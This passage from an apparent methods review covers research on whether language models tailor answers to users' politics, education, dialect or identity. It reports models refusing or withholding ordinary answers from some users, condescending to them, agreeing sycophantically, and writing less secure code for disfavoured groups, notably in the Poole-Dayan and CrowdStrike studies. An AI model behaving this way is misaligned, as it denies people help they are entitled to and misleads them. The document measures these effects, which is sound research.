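*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 2,700 user profiles combining political ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The other traits had small and inconsistent effects. The models responded strongly to stated political views and hardly at all to views they could only have guessed from demographics.

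Loaded wording is a more realistic cue. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed terms such as "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants" in otherwise identical questions, the open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of pairs and the closed models in 4.2%. These terms may suggest the user's politics, but they also carry assumptions, so a model could change its answer without inferring anything about the user.

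Refusals can hide part of the effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the biography prompts, and failed more often for conservative users than for liberal ones. The researchers left the model out of that comparison. A tester should report such a gap separately, because answering one group less often is also a way of treating users differently.

*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) varied users' identity and opinion separately. Thirteen models commented on invented news events for users who supplied a political profile, a first-person opinion, both or neither. Judge models scored each reply from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Kimi K2.5's replies differed by up to 15.8 points between profiles. But they moved against stated opinions, and were 5.2 points further left when the user's opinion leaned right than when it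 leaned left. A test that varied only stated opinions would have made Kimi look resistant to sycophancy. Llama-3.3-70B followed stated opinions more than profiles, with a difference of 10.3 points between opinions and 4.6 between profiles. Across all 13 models, those more affected by profiles tended to be less affected by opinions (a rank correlation of −0.76).

Even here, the profiles described groups by their political alignment, so the models had to infer a position on the issue but not the user's general politics. Most of the evidence on users who only imply their politics still comes from the older models tested in the ChatGPT study and in Jain and colleagues' work.

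### Separating facts from values

People disagree about how much of this movement is a fault. Some think an answer about contested values may reasonably start from the user's outlook. If someone is choosing between giving to their church and to a climate charity, advice that ignores what they care about won't be much help. Some researchers build benchmarks that reward models for adopting a community's perspective when asked. An answer that isn't tailored to the user may also already suit one side better, as with recommendations of universities.

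The opposing view is that facts and balance must not depend on who asks. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu recommend that providers not personalise answers at all when users want information. Jain and colleagues take a middle position. They think that reflecting a user's perspective may help with personal advice, but that in political discussions a model should recognise the user's views and still introduce others.

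Users may not notice the tailoring, which is one reason for caution. Fu and colleagues had judges flag replies that left out one side's facts or arguments, using a scheme inspired by OpenAI's 2025 report on political bias. The judges flagged 9% of replies when the models had no information about the user, 20% when they had a profile and 28% when the user stated an opinion. Profiles moved the models' positions but left fewer obvious signs of bias than opinions did.

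A tester can avoid taking sides on all of this at once by sorting the questions first.

| Question | What may vary | What counts as a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Did unemployment rise last year? | Wording and examples | Any change in the facts |
| What would a higher minimum wage do? | Wording, examples and level of detail | Leaving out a major effect for some users |
| Should the minimum wage go up? | Disputed | False claims or missing counterarguments; on the stricter view, any change of position |

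Wei and colleagues' simplest experiment is a useful template for testing factual questions. They first checked that language models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, then added a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the false sum. The models tended to change their answer and agree with the user. They had already rejected the false sums, so ignorance couldn't explain the change.

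To test for tailoring, the tester would replace the stated claim with a cue to the user's politics, and ask some questions whose true answers are awkward for conservatives and some whose true answers are awkward for liberals. Suppose the truth suits conservatives in 50 questions and liberals in another 50. With no cue, the model answers 44 of the first set and 43 of the second correctly. When the user seems conservative, it answers 46 and 38 correctly. The gap between the two sets grows from 2 percentage points to 16, so the answers have shifted 14 points towards the user's views. A cue that only made the model less accurate would lower both scores and leave the gap about the same.

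For questions about effects, graders need a checklist of the main facts and arguments on each side, written in advance. Without knowing which user received an answer, they can then mark which items it includes. If users do state claims, graders also need to know which claims deserve agreement. SycoDrift, the evaluation in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), labels each claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that agreeing with a user who is right doesn't count as sycophancy.

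The tester can report the net shift for value questions separately, along with how often the answers still included the other side's main arguments. Readers who disagree about tailoring can then apply their own standard to the same results.

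## Testing whether some users get worse answers

Even a model that doesn't tell users what they want to hear may give worse answers to people who seem uneducated, write in dialect or make spelling mistakes, and those people may be the least able to notice. But several things can look like a worse answer, including an answer that serves the user well.

### A plain answer or a poor one

Suppose somebody asks, in clumsy English, whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. A model that would explain the bleeding risk in technical terms to a doctor might respond in any of these ways:

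| Kind of answer | Example | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler | "No. Together they can make you bleed. Ask a pharmacist what else you can take." | The key facts and next steps are all there, in plainer words |
| Less accurate | "Yes, if you take it with food." | More errors on questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user |
| Refusal or condescension | "This is too complicated for you." | More refusals, or more replies that readers find demeaning without knowing who got them |
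| Deliberate withholding | "Some painkillers can upset the stomach." | The right answer was available, and the model left it out because of who was asking |

Plain language is not a fault in itself, since a good pharmacist would also give the simpler answer. Graders can check each answer against an expert's list of essential facts to see whether anything important is missing. They should also count refusals separately, because many benchmarks treat anything except the right option as a failure, and a model that declines to answer then scores the same as one that gives dangerous advice. Tone needs a separate mark too, because a correct answer can still be insulting.

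Deliberate withholding is the hardest explanation to establish, and lower accuracy alone isn't enough evidence for it. A user's biography can distract the model with irrelevant text, and dialect changes the wording of the question. The model may also have learned from forums where clumsy questions got careless replies, so that it predicts a poor answer without holding back a good one. If it answers other users correctly, that rules out ignorance but not these other explanations. Better evidence would be written reasoning in which the model reaches the right answer, then gives the user's lack of schooling as a reason to omit it.

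"Sandbagging" sounds like an accusation of intent, but the experiments behind the term mostly measured accuracy.

### How large is the gap?

Suppose a tester asks 1,000 questions twice, once as an educated user and once as an uneducated one. For the uneducated user, 70 answers change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 82% to 78%.

Every question appears in both versions, so only the answers that change affect the gap:

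standard error = √(70 + 30 − (70 − 30)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 1 percentage point

The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the gap, from about 2 to 6 points. A tester who treated the two sets of answers as unrelated would get a larger standard error:

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 1,000) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The interval would then run from about 0.5 to 7.5. It is wider because one set of questions could be harder than the other, which can't happen when the questions are the same.

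Overall scores can be close even when many individual answers change. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) gave four models 433 engineering questions in both Persian and English. Compared with Persian, scores in English ranged from 0.2 points lower (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 2.5 points higher (Grok 4), and the pooled difference wasn't significant. Many individual answers changed, but about as many were correct only in English as only in Persian. Only five questions changed in the same direction for at least three of the models, so faulty translation probably wasn't the cause. There could still be a real difference between the languages, since Grok 4's confidence interval reached 6 points.

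The interval in the invented example covers uncertainty about the questions, but not about the users, since each version has only one.

### Jimmy, Alexei and Dr Williams

Ethan Perez and colleagues, who introduced the political biographies in 2022, also used biographies to test for sandbagging. They described the user as either very educated or very uneducated, then asked questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The models gave less accurate answers to users described as uneducated. Training on human approval could explain this, if raters who know little about a subject prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

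Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that Perez and colleagues tested models that weren't publicly available and reported no scores without a biography. Without those scores, we can't tell whether one description lowered accuracy or the other raised it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues added a baseline with no biography. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ benchmark, with and without a user biography before each question. The users included Dr Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist with a Harvard PhD; Jimmy, who fixes old cars in small-town Texas and "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, who fishes near his Russian village and writes broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were less accurate for the less educated users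 than with no biography. Overall, accuracy dropped most for the user who was both less educated and not a native English speaker.

Jimmy and Dr Williams differ in much more than education. In a smaller experiment, Poole-Dayan and colleagues varied only education and country, keeping the hobbies identical and the wording very similar. The table gives the percentage of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

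| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's 25-point gap between the two Iranian users is far too large to be chance. GPT-4 barely changed here, though it lost two to three points with another set of less educated users. Llama's results show why it isn't enough to compare against a prompt with no biography. Llama lost at least 11 points for every user and did worse for the educated American than for the uneducated one, so much of its drop seems to come from having any biography in the prompt.

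Claude's lower accuracy is partly due to refusals, which counted as failures. Across both benchmarks, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.8% from educated foreign users and 3.6% when it saw no biography. For less educated Americans the rate was 3.0%, so lack of education alone didn't cause the extra refusals.

The researchers read the refusals and judged 43.7% of Claude's replies to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking. The figure was under 1% for educated users and for the other models. Some of the replies they quote contain the right answer. Claude told Alexei, in mock-broken English, that the chart he asked about was a bar graph. In another reply, it wrote as if it came from a village itself and knew little about money. That looks more like Claude adopting the user's character than talking down to him, though a real person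 in Alexei's position would probably be offended either way.

Some refusals come closer to deliberate withholding. Claude told one user that a question's terminology seemed outside the scope of his life in a small village, but it answered the same question for other users. It also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks. It may have inferred malicious intent from the questions about weapons, but that is an unlikely reason for refusing to say when ovulation occurs. The reason a model gives for refusing may be false, but these replies connect the refusal to the user, which an accuracy score can't do.

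The biographies are caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. The models are also several generations old.

### The effect doesn't always replicate

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested the very educated and very uneducated biographies on six models with 750 hand-checked reasoning questions. Average accuracy fell by about 1 point with either biography, and was 0.1 points higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. Neither difference was significant. Claude 3 Opus was among the six models, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the conflict with Poole-Dayan and colleagues. The two studies also used different questions, and a reasoning test gives a model little chance to repeat misconceptions to less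 educated users.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025; a different paper from the 2024 study of harmful requests with the same title) suggests that accuracy depends on whether the user's self-description is relevant to the question. The researchers put self-descriptions before factual questions and told the models to answer objectively. On yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical research, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40% with no description, 48% when the user had a relevant background and 18% when the description was unrelated. Random guessing would score about 33%, so 18% suggests that the model often gave no answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell less, from 53% to 44%.

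Signs of low expertise had mixed effects. On the same questions, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 31% for users at the lowest reading level and 41% for those at the highest. But it scored 49% for users with little authority in the subject, such as school students, and 45% for senior experts.

Akpinar and colleagues also sorted 2,000 cases in which an unrelated description had changed whether the answer was correct. Some cases fell into more than one group.

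| What the model did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Said it didn't know | 868 |
| Remarked that the question didn't fit the user | 565 |
| Withheld the answer because of the user's inferred intent | 229 |
| Refused because the question was irrelevant to the user | 206 |
| Refused on ethical grounds because of who the user was | 65 |
| Answered as if it were the user | 35 |

An accuracy score would not distinguish between these responses. One model refused to tell a safecracker that Greece's parliament is called the Vouli, and lectured him about illegal activity instead. Another said its knowledge was limited to dentistry because the user was an orthodontist. A model that mistakes the user's profession for its own may also claim not to know about unrelated subjects, such as rivers. Some of the 868 claims of ignorance may therefore reflect confusion rather than withholding, even though the models usually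 knew the answer when no one had described the user.

### Less complete answers from newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the original biographies on the models of 2026. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest current test in *MIRA*. They worded 60 low-risk medical questions as someone with high or low health literacy might, rather than describing the user, and sent them in English and Chinese to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Another model scored how much important content each answer lacked, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

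The models almost never avoided a question, and two medically trained annotators who checked 230 answers found no factual errors. But all five models gave less complete answers to the low-literacy wording, with fewer explanations and concrete next steps. In formal English, the scores were worse by 0.08 to 0.15 points, which is a small effect. The best and worst models differed by 0.79 points, so a user's choice of chatbot mattered far more than their wording.

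Even this small effect may not be entirely a fault. Xu and colleagues penalised missing substance, not plain language, but their high-literacy questions also gave clearer context, which may lead to a fuller answer whoever is asking. A tester should report omissions that suit no one, such as when to see a doctor, separately from those that may suit some people, such as how a vaccine works for someone who only wants to know whether to have it.

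*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) found that the wording of a request also affected writing tasks. The study used a model to translate real Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open-weight models on 5,000 of the translations. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did copy weak organisation and limited vocabulary. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish a letter because their English is poor may therefore get a letter with correct spelling and a muddled structure.

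Each one-point improvement in an aspect of the prompt's fluency, on a four-point scale, was associated with an answer scoring 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale. A model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. "Content", which includes how fully the writer develops their ideas, had one of the strongest associations with answer quality, and a vague request gives any model less information. Zhou and colleagues tried to account for this by giving the grader a good translation of the original request. But the model answering the prompt didn't have that translation, and human readers rated the varied prompts 4.13 out of 5 for keeping the original meaning.

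### Marked down for dialect

A model that judges a user unfavorably might give them less help, but researchers have tested for unfavorable judgments more thoroughly than for worse help. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported that language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) later tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models gave yes-or-no judgments on 35 short texts, each written in both standard American English and African American English with the same content.

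| Judgment | Change with African American English (percentage points) | Models that moved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Would hire | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Angry | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Some would defend the lower marks for professional tone, because many employers expect standard English in a business letter. Judging the speaker uneducated is harder to defend, because African American English has its own consistent grammar and many educated people speak it. Calling the text toxic is worse, because its content is the same as in the standard English version.

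When Törnberg changed only the name in a biography, all 19 models favoured people with Black names for hiring, by 3 points on average. He suggests that developers may have overcorrected the kind of bias that outsiders test for most often. A tester who tried only names and hiring would conclude that these models slightly favour Black people, and would miss that they heavily penalise the dialect.

The models in this experiment only rated an author, so we can't tell how they would answer a user whose schooling they rated poorly. The answer could be worse, simpler or unchanged. Tonneau and colleagues found that one small model recommended lower salaries in response to dialect, but the wording itself may have caused the difference.

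### Typos and doubt in medical questions

Medicine is a good test case because an expert can say what the answer should be. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They added typos and extra spaces, made the writer sound unsure with words like "maybe" and "sort of", or made the language more colourful with exclamations like "wow". Then they asked four models, including GPT-4, whether the patient could manage at home.

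All the edits made the advice less stable. Typos raised the rate of changed recommendations by 7 percentage points, uncertain language by 10 and colourful language by 13. The direction of the changes matters more to patients than their number. Colourful language raised the rate of advice to manage at home instead of getting care by 6.5 points, and uncertain language raised it by 3. Typos raised it by 1 point, which was not statistically significant, so most of the changes they caused probably cancelled each other out.

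A patient's writing style can carry medical information, since someone who sounds unsure about a symptom may have a milder one. Comparing models with medically trained people helps show whether a change in advice is reasonable. For *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students answered the same questions as four models. The students' decisions stayed more consistent than the models' when the patient's gender or style changed. The students were also much more willing to let patients manage at home, so a model can be more cautious than people on average and still be swayed more by style.

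Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, tested newer models, but they varied a trait of the patient, not of the person asking. They added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion to each of 2,364 exam questions for doctors. The accuracy of OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, fell by 7.2 points when the patient was described as homosexual and by 2.7 points when the patient was described as heterosexual. The second drop is a control for the effect of adding a sentence.

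GPT-5.1 looked much steadier on multiple-choice questions. It lost 1.4 points with "homosexual" and 0.8 with "heterosexual", a difference that wasn't significant. When Testoni and Calixto removed the answer options, it lost 3.8 points with "homosexual" and 0.6 with "heterosexual". In one case it correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV when the patient was described as homosexual, though nothing else in the case suggested HIV. Multiple-choice options may hide this sort of error by leaving out the stereotyped answer.

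The study also asked each question ten times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. Hospitals could use such a measure to decide which cases a doctor should check. When the patient was homosexual, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell by 3 points but its confidence hardly changed, so doctors who checked only low-confidence answers could miss many of the extra mistakes.

### Less secure code for Tibet

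The most serious accusation of unequal quality concerns code. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike reports testing DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of who the code was for. With no description, 19% of the code had security flaws, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

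CrowdStrike ran each task five times, so every description produced 250 pieces of code. If the 19% also comes from 250 pieces and the two sets are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 8-point difference runs from about 1 to 16 points. Comparing the sets task by task might narrow it. But CrowdStrike tried 120 descriptions, and the most striking of so many results tends to overstate the true effect.

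DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, and sometimes a remark that helping a sensitive group might be against policy, but it replied only that it couldn't assist. This is real evidence of withholding, because the model had worked out how to do the task before it refused.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training on the Chinese government's values may have given these names negative associations, which then made unrelated work worse. That explanation is plausible but untested. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have replied publicly, and it has since released several newer models. The descriptions also came in the developer's instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that R1 would react the same way if it inferred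 from an ordinary chat that a user was Tibetan.

### Small effects in real chats

Most of these experiments used cues or questions that were likely to produce a difference. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's researchers instead took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a different name, such as Melissa or Anthony. GPT-4o then compared the answers, and its comparisons showed no significant difference in the average quality of GPT-4o mini's answers by gender or race.

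They also looked for answers that reflected harmful stereotypes, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because answers vary from run to run, they subtracted the cases where the stereotype was reversed. On random English chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% in every model. The rate was higher when users asked for a story, at over 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the newer models stayed below 1% on every task.

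The study by Eloundou and colleagues is strong evidence that a name alone rarely changed ChatGPT's answers much. They had access to millions of real requests, which outsiders lack, and human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender stereotypes (a correlation of 0.86). Agreement about race was lower, with a correlation of only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names, so the evidence about race is weaker.

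Names are also a mild cue, as Weeber and colleagues' comparison showed. Replaying one person's message under another name keeps the spelling, dialect and topic the same. For example, Jimmy's question would still contain "schoolin'" under Dr Williams's name. The test therefore can't detect a worse answer caused by any of those features.

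## Finding out whether the inference caused the difference

Suppose two people ask a chatbot what salary to request for the same job. One is 23 and has been discussing job applications in the chat. The other is 58 and has been planning a luxury cruise. The chatbot suggests $70,000 to the first and $74,000 to the second. It may have inferred their ages and used them, or it may have reacted to the earlier discussion of job applications without inferring anything about who was asking.

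How to close the gap depends on its cause. If the model acts on an inferred age, the developer has to change what the model infers or what it does with the inference. If the model reacts to talk of job hunting, hiding everyone's age wouldn't close the gap, and a 58-year-old who mentioned applying for jobs would also get the lower figure.

### Three ways to separate the explanations

One test holds the topic constant by comparing users of different ages whose earlier chats covered the same topic. If the gap disappears, the difference in topics caused it. But the model may still have inferred age from the topic. For example, it might guess that job hunters are young and suggest less for that reason, and matching the topics would remove this effect too. A sharper control keeps the topic but changes whether users are talking about themselves or someone else. A mother helping her daughter apply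 for jobs uses much the same words as the daughter would, but a reader would guess a different age.

**After the model answers, the tester can ask** what age it took the user to be. Asking first could prompt it to consider age. If the model's guesses differ between two users but its advice doesn't, it didn't act on the guess. Stated guesses are shaky evidence, though. Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Artificial Impressions*, turned to probes because models reported their impressions of users inconsistently. A model can also base its guess on the answer it just gave, so it is safer to ask in a copy of the chat that stops before the answer.

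A tester can change the model's belief about the user internally, by steering. This rules out topic and wording as the cause of a new answer. But it only shows what the belief could do, and steering may change the model's internal state much more than any real message does. A stricter test removes the difference between how the model internally represents two users, then checks whether the difference in its answers to them disappears.

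### Five kinds of advice after someone else's chat

Kearney, Binns and Gal started the dispute with *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025). They placed each of the 8,011 conversations in PRISM, written by 1,396 people, before questions about salaries, government benefits, law, medicine and politically charged facts. The questions were the same for everyone, and the right answers didn't depend on who was asking. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered as if the person who wrote the earlier conversation had asked.

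The answers varied with the author's identity in all five areas. In some areas, the models answered more than half the questions differently for Black and White users, or for women and men. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users and were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits. Older people got lower salary figures, more conservative answers on political facts and less encouragement to see a doctor.

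The differences are less serious than "more than half the questions" suggests. Kearney and colleagues counted a question if the difference between two groups was statistically significant, and with thousands of chats behind each question, even a very small difference can be significant. They had also picked the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where answers are easiest to change. The largest average salary gap was just over $400.

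Kearney and colleagues show that advice depends on the earlier chat, and that this dependence differs a little between groups. They attribute the medical differences to hidden inferences about the user's identity, but their design can't establish that. They controlled for whether PRISM had told participants to discuss their values, something controversial or anything they liked, but not for what people then chose to discuss. They also acknowledge that some users may have stated their identity outright.

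### Small gaps between groups, large gaps between chats

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated the experiment and measured how big the differences were. They used 50 questions from each of the five areas and three other models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B). They also added 26,521 English chats to PRISM from the Community Alignment Dataset, whose participants live in India and the United States.

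Where salary advice differed significantly, the gap between the two groups furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other areas, the average gap ranged from 0.75 percentage points for law to 2.5 for benefits. The largest gap was about 2.5 questions out of 50. By contrast, individual chat histories changed the recommended salary by up to $20,000.

Comparing $360 with $20,000 is somewhat unfair, since the first is a gap between averages and the second comes from the most extreme pair among thousands of chats. Still, the small gaps were inconsistent. Kearney and colleagues found lower salary figures for older users, while Neplenbroek and colleagues report slightly lower ones for younger users. The two studies used different models, so each model could have its own stereotype about age, but a stereotype common to both wouldn't reverse between studies.

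### Could the models tell who was writing?

Neplenbroek and colleagues then checked whether a model could infer the traits at all. They gave the PRISM chats to Kimi K2.6, a stronger model than the three that gave the advice, and asked it to choose each user's traits from a list. Kimi answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 chats. The table gives micro-averaged F1, which is the same as accuracy for questions with one answer per person.

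| Trait | Kimi K2.6 | Always the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the majority baseline on two of the seven traits. It did no better than random guessing on education, and it never classified anyone as 55 or over. Predictions that score below the majority baseline can still contain some information, as the invented test of native English speakers showed, so Kimi's predictions of the other traits may have been informative. Neplenbroek and colleagues had turned off its reasoning mode to save computing time.

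Probes on Gemma and Llama did poorly too. They usually beat the baselines in some later layers, but the best macro F1 was about 0.4 when the probe chose among all the groups. It was about 0.7, where chance is 0.5, when the probe chose between two groups of equal size, which were often far apart, such as people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Chen and colleagues' probes had scored above 0.9 on invented chats. The low scores don't rule out an inference, because these probes read only the last token, and Arora and colleagues found that a model may keep its inferences about a user elsewhere. But they make it unlikely that the models had formed clear inferences about most of these people.

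### What predicted the advice

Neplenbroek and colleagues found little sign of inference, so they looked for what did predict the advice. They fitted a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful features towards zero, using the users' traits and each chat's topic, emotions, politeness, readability, length and vocabulary. Topic was generally the best predictor. For Llama's salary advice on the Community Alignment chats, the regression explained 78% of the variation. Llama tended to suggest higher salaries in chats about luxury travel and lower ones in chats about tight budgets or job searches.

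Other effects were harder to explain by a belief about the user. People who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor. A chat about abortion made Gemma's legal answers more favourable to the user and Qwen's less favourable.

Topic wasn't the best predictor in every dataset. The Community Alignment Dataset gave most participants one of 560 set opening prompts, which served as very precise topic labels, while PRISM has only 22 broad topics. In PRISM, the kinds of words in the chat and the concreteness of the language predicted Qwen's salary advice better than any topic did, and topic played no part in predicting its political answers.

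The most direct comparison sorts pairs of PRISM users by whether they belong to the same group and whether they discussed the same topic. The table gives the average difference, across all traits, between the salaries Gemma recommended to the two users in a pair.

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed different topics got figures $1,678 apart, compared with $1,508 for two people from different groups who discussed the same topic. Relative to a pair that shares both group and topic, a difference in topic adds $184 to the gap and a difference in group adds $14. If the topics already differ, a difference in group adds only $3.

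However, two people who share a group and a topic are still $1,494 apart. The models always gave their most likely answer, so this isn't variation between runs. Topic matters more than group in the table, but most of the difference between two users comes from something in their particular chats that neither label captures. It could be a narrower subject, the wording or the chatbot's earlier replies.

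Tonneau and colleagues had already tried matching topics, using some chat histories that began with the same prompt. Histories by Black and White users shifted the models' answers in almost identical ways. This was also true of the unmatched PRISM histories, so there was little difference that topic could have caused.

### How a topic can disadvantage a group

A model that never infers anyone's age can still give younger people worse advice if they raise different subjects. For a single topic:

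gap = (share of group A that raises it − share of group B) × effect of the topic

Suppose talk of job hunting lowers the salary a model recommends by $1,000, and it comes up in 30% of younger people's chats and 10% of older people's. The average recommendation is then $200 lower for younger people, even though the model takes off the same $1,000 whenever someone mentions job hunting, whatever their age, and nothing otherwise.

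In PRISM, for example, younger users talked more about job searches, which was associated with lower salary figures. Women and non-binary users talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and got more liberal answers to factual political questions. Users are unlikely to think of avoiding these subjects to get better advice later in the chat, so the disadvantage is hard to notice or escape.

Neplenbroek and colleagues describe topic as a proxy for the group "to some extent", and their results support that qualification. Adding topic to their regression reduced the influence of users' traits by about 14% on average. The reduction averaged only about 7% on PRISM, where topic should be most useful as a proxy because people chose their own subjects. The 22 topics may be too broad to capture the rest of the influence, which could also come from style or from an inference that the probes missed.

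They also told Llama and Qwen to reflect on bias based on inferred or stated traits and to keep their advice fair. The number of significant group differences fell from 13 to 1 on political questions, but stayed at 10 for benefits and 12 for salaries. This fits the idea that the salary gaps don't depend on a belief the model can set aside when asked, though a model can fail to follow such an instruction for other reasons.

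Both studies paired chats with questions artificially. Paid participants wrote the chats, and a question about overtime law might follow a conversation about somebody's dog. When a real user asks for salary advice after discussing a job search, the two are probably related, and the earlier chat may contain facts that should affect the answer.

### Same facts, different style

Two people's chats differ in style as well as topic. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) held the content constant and varied the style. He had two models rewrite complaints that Americans had made about banks and lenders. Each complaint appeared in 36 styles, meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided whether the customer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

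On 1,000 complaints kept for the final test, the systems treated styles associated with older, better-educated and higher-status people slightly more generously, but payment rates never differed by more than half a percentage point. Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money more often, 2.6% to 6.3% of the time depending on the system. For one system, Priest estimated that style effects found in both models' rewrites explained only 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Most of the rest depended on which model did the rewriting and how it happened to phrase things.

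When asked about the writers, GPT-4o-mini labelled 96% of the versions "young" and 92% "college". Because these labels hardly varied, they can't explain why the model's decisions did. The model may have inferred more about the writers than its labels show, but the simpler explanation is that it reacted directly to grammar, vocabulary and politeness.

One AI checker found that 3.3% of the rewritten versions it examined had changed a fact that could affect the decision, and another found 11.7%. The disagreements over money were nearly as common among the versions that neither checker flagged.

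### A tenfold belief and a 2% difference

The models in Neplenbroek and colleagues' study had trouble telling who was writing. In August 2026, a follow-up to *What gives you away*, the study of emojis and other small cues, tested what happens when the model has clearly noticed, using GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. One invented user mentioned Aspen and boarding school over several turns, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating their apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the author asked what income the model thought they had only after it had answered.

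Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at about $85,000. These estimates differed about tenfold, but its salary advice differed by about 2%, at about $147,500 for the first user and $145,000 for the second. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 refused to estimate an income, but it cited Aspen and boarding school as cues.

A small percentage difference can still be a substantial sum. The $2,500 difference between Gemini's two figures is about seven times the average significant gap between groups that Neplenbroek and colleagues found. But with so few conversations, it could easily be due to chance.

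Names gave a similar result. In invented stories, the models gave a character called José an income of about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. When users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. The models also received questions about chest symptoms under six names, and none of their 40 replies dismissed the symptoms as probably nothing.

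Suggestions for books and holidays differed between users. A book request that began "hii" and included a smiling emoji tended to get romance, while a blunt one got science fiction and thrillers. The models later said that the first user was probably a woman, and sometimes cited the emoji. In travel advice, users who seemed female heard more about safety and wellness, and those who seemed male heard more about surfing and nightlife.

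The author guesses that post-training left the stereotypes in place and taught the models when not to use them. Acting on class in salary advice looks like discrimination, while acting on gender in a book suggestion can seem like personalisation. That is plausible, but a request for a book also leaves more open than a request for salary advice. A job has a market rate, whereas almost any book could be suggested, so a small cue can more easily change the suggestion.

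The book test has a worse problem, which is that a playful message might get a playful book whoever wrote it. The model also stated its guess after recommending romance, so it could have based the guess partly on its own recommendation. Asking for a book in a message with the same emoji and the line "it's for my brother" would show how much of the effect comes from the tone.

### When the internal picture changes and the answer doesn't

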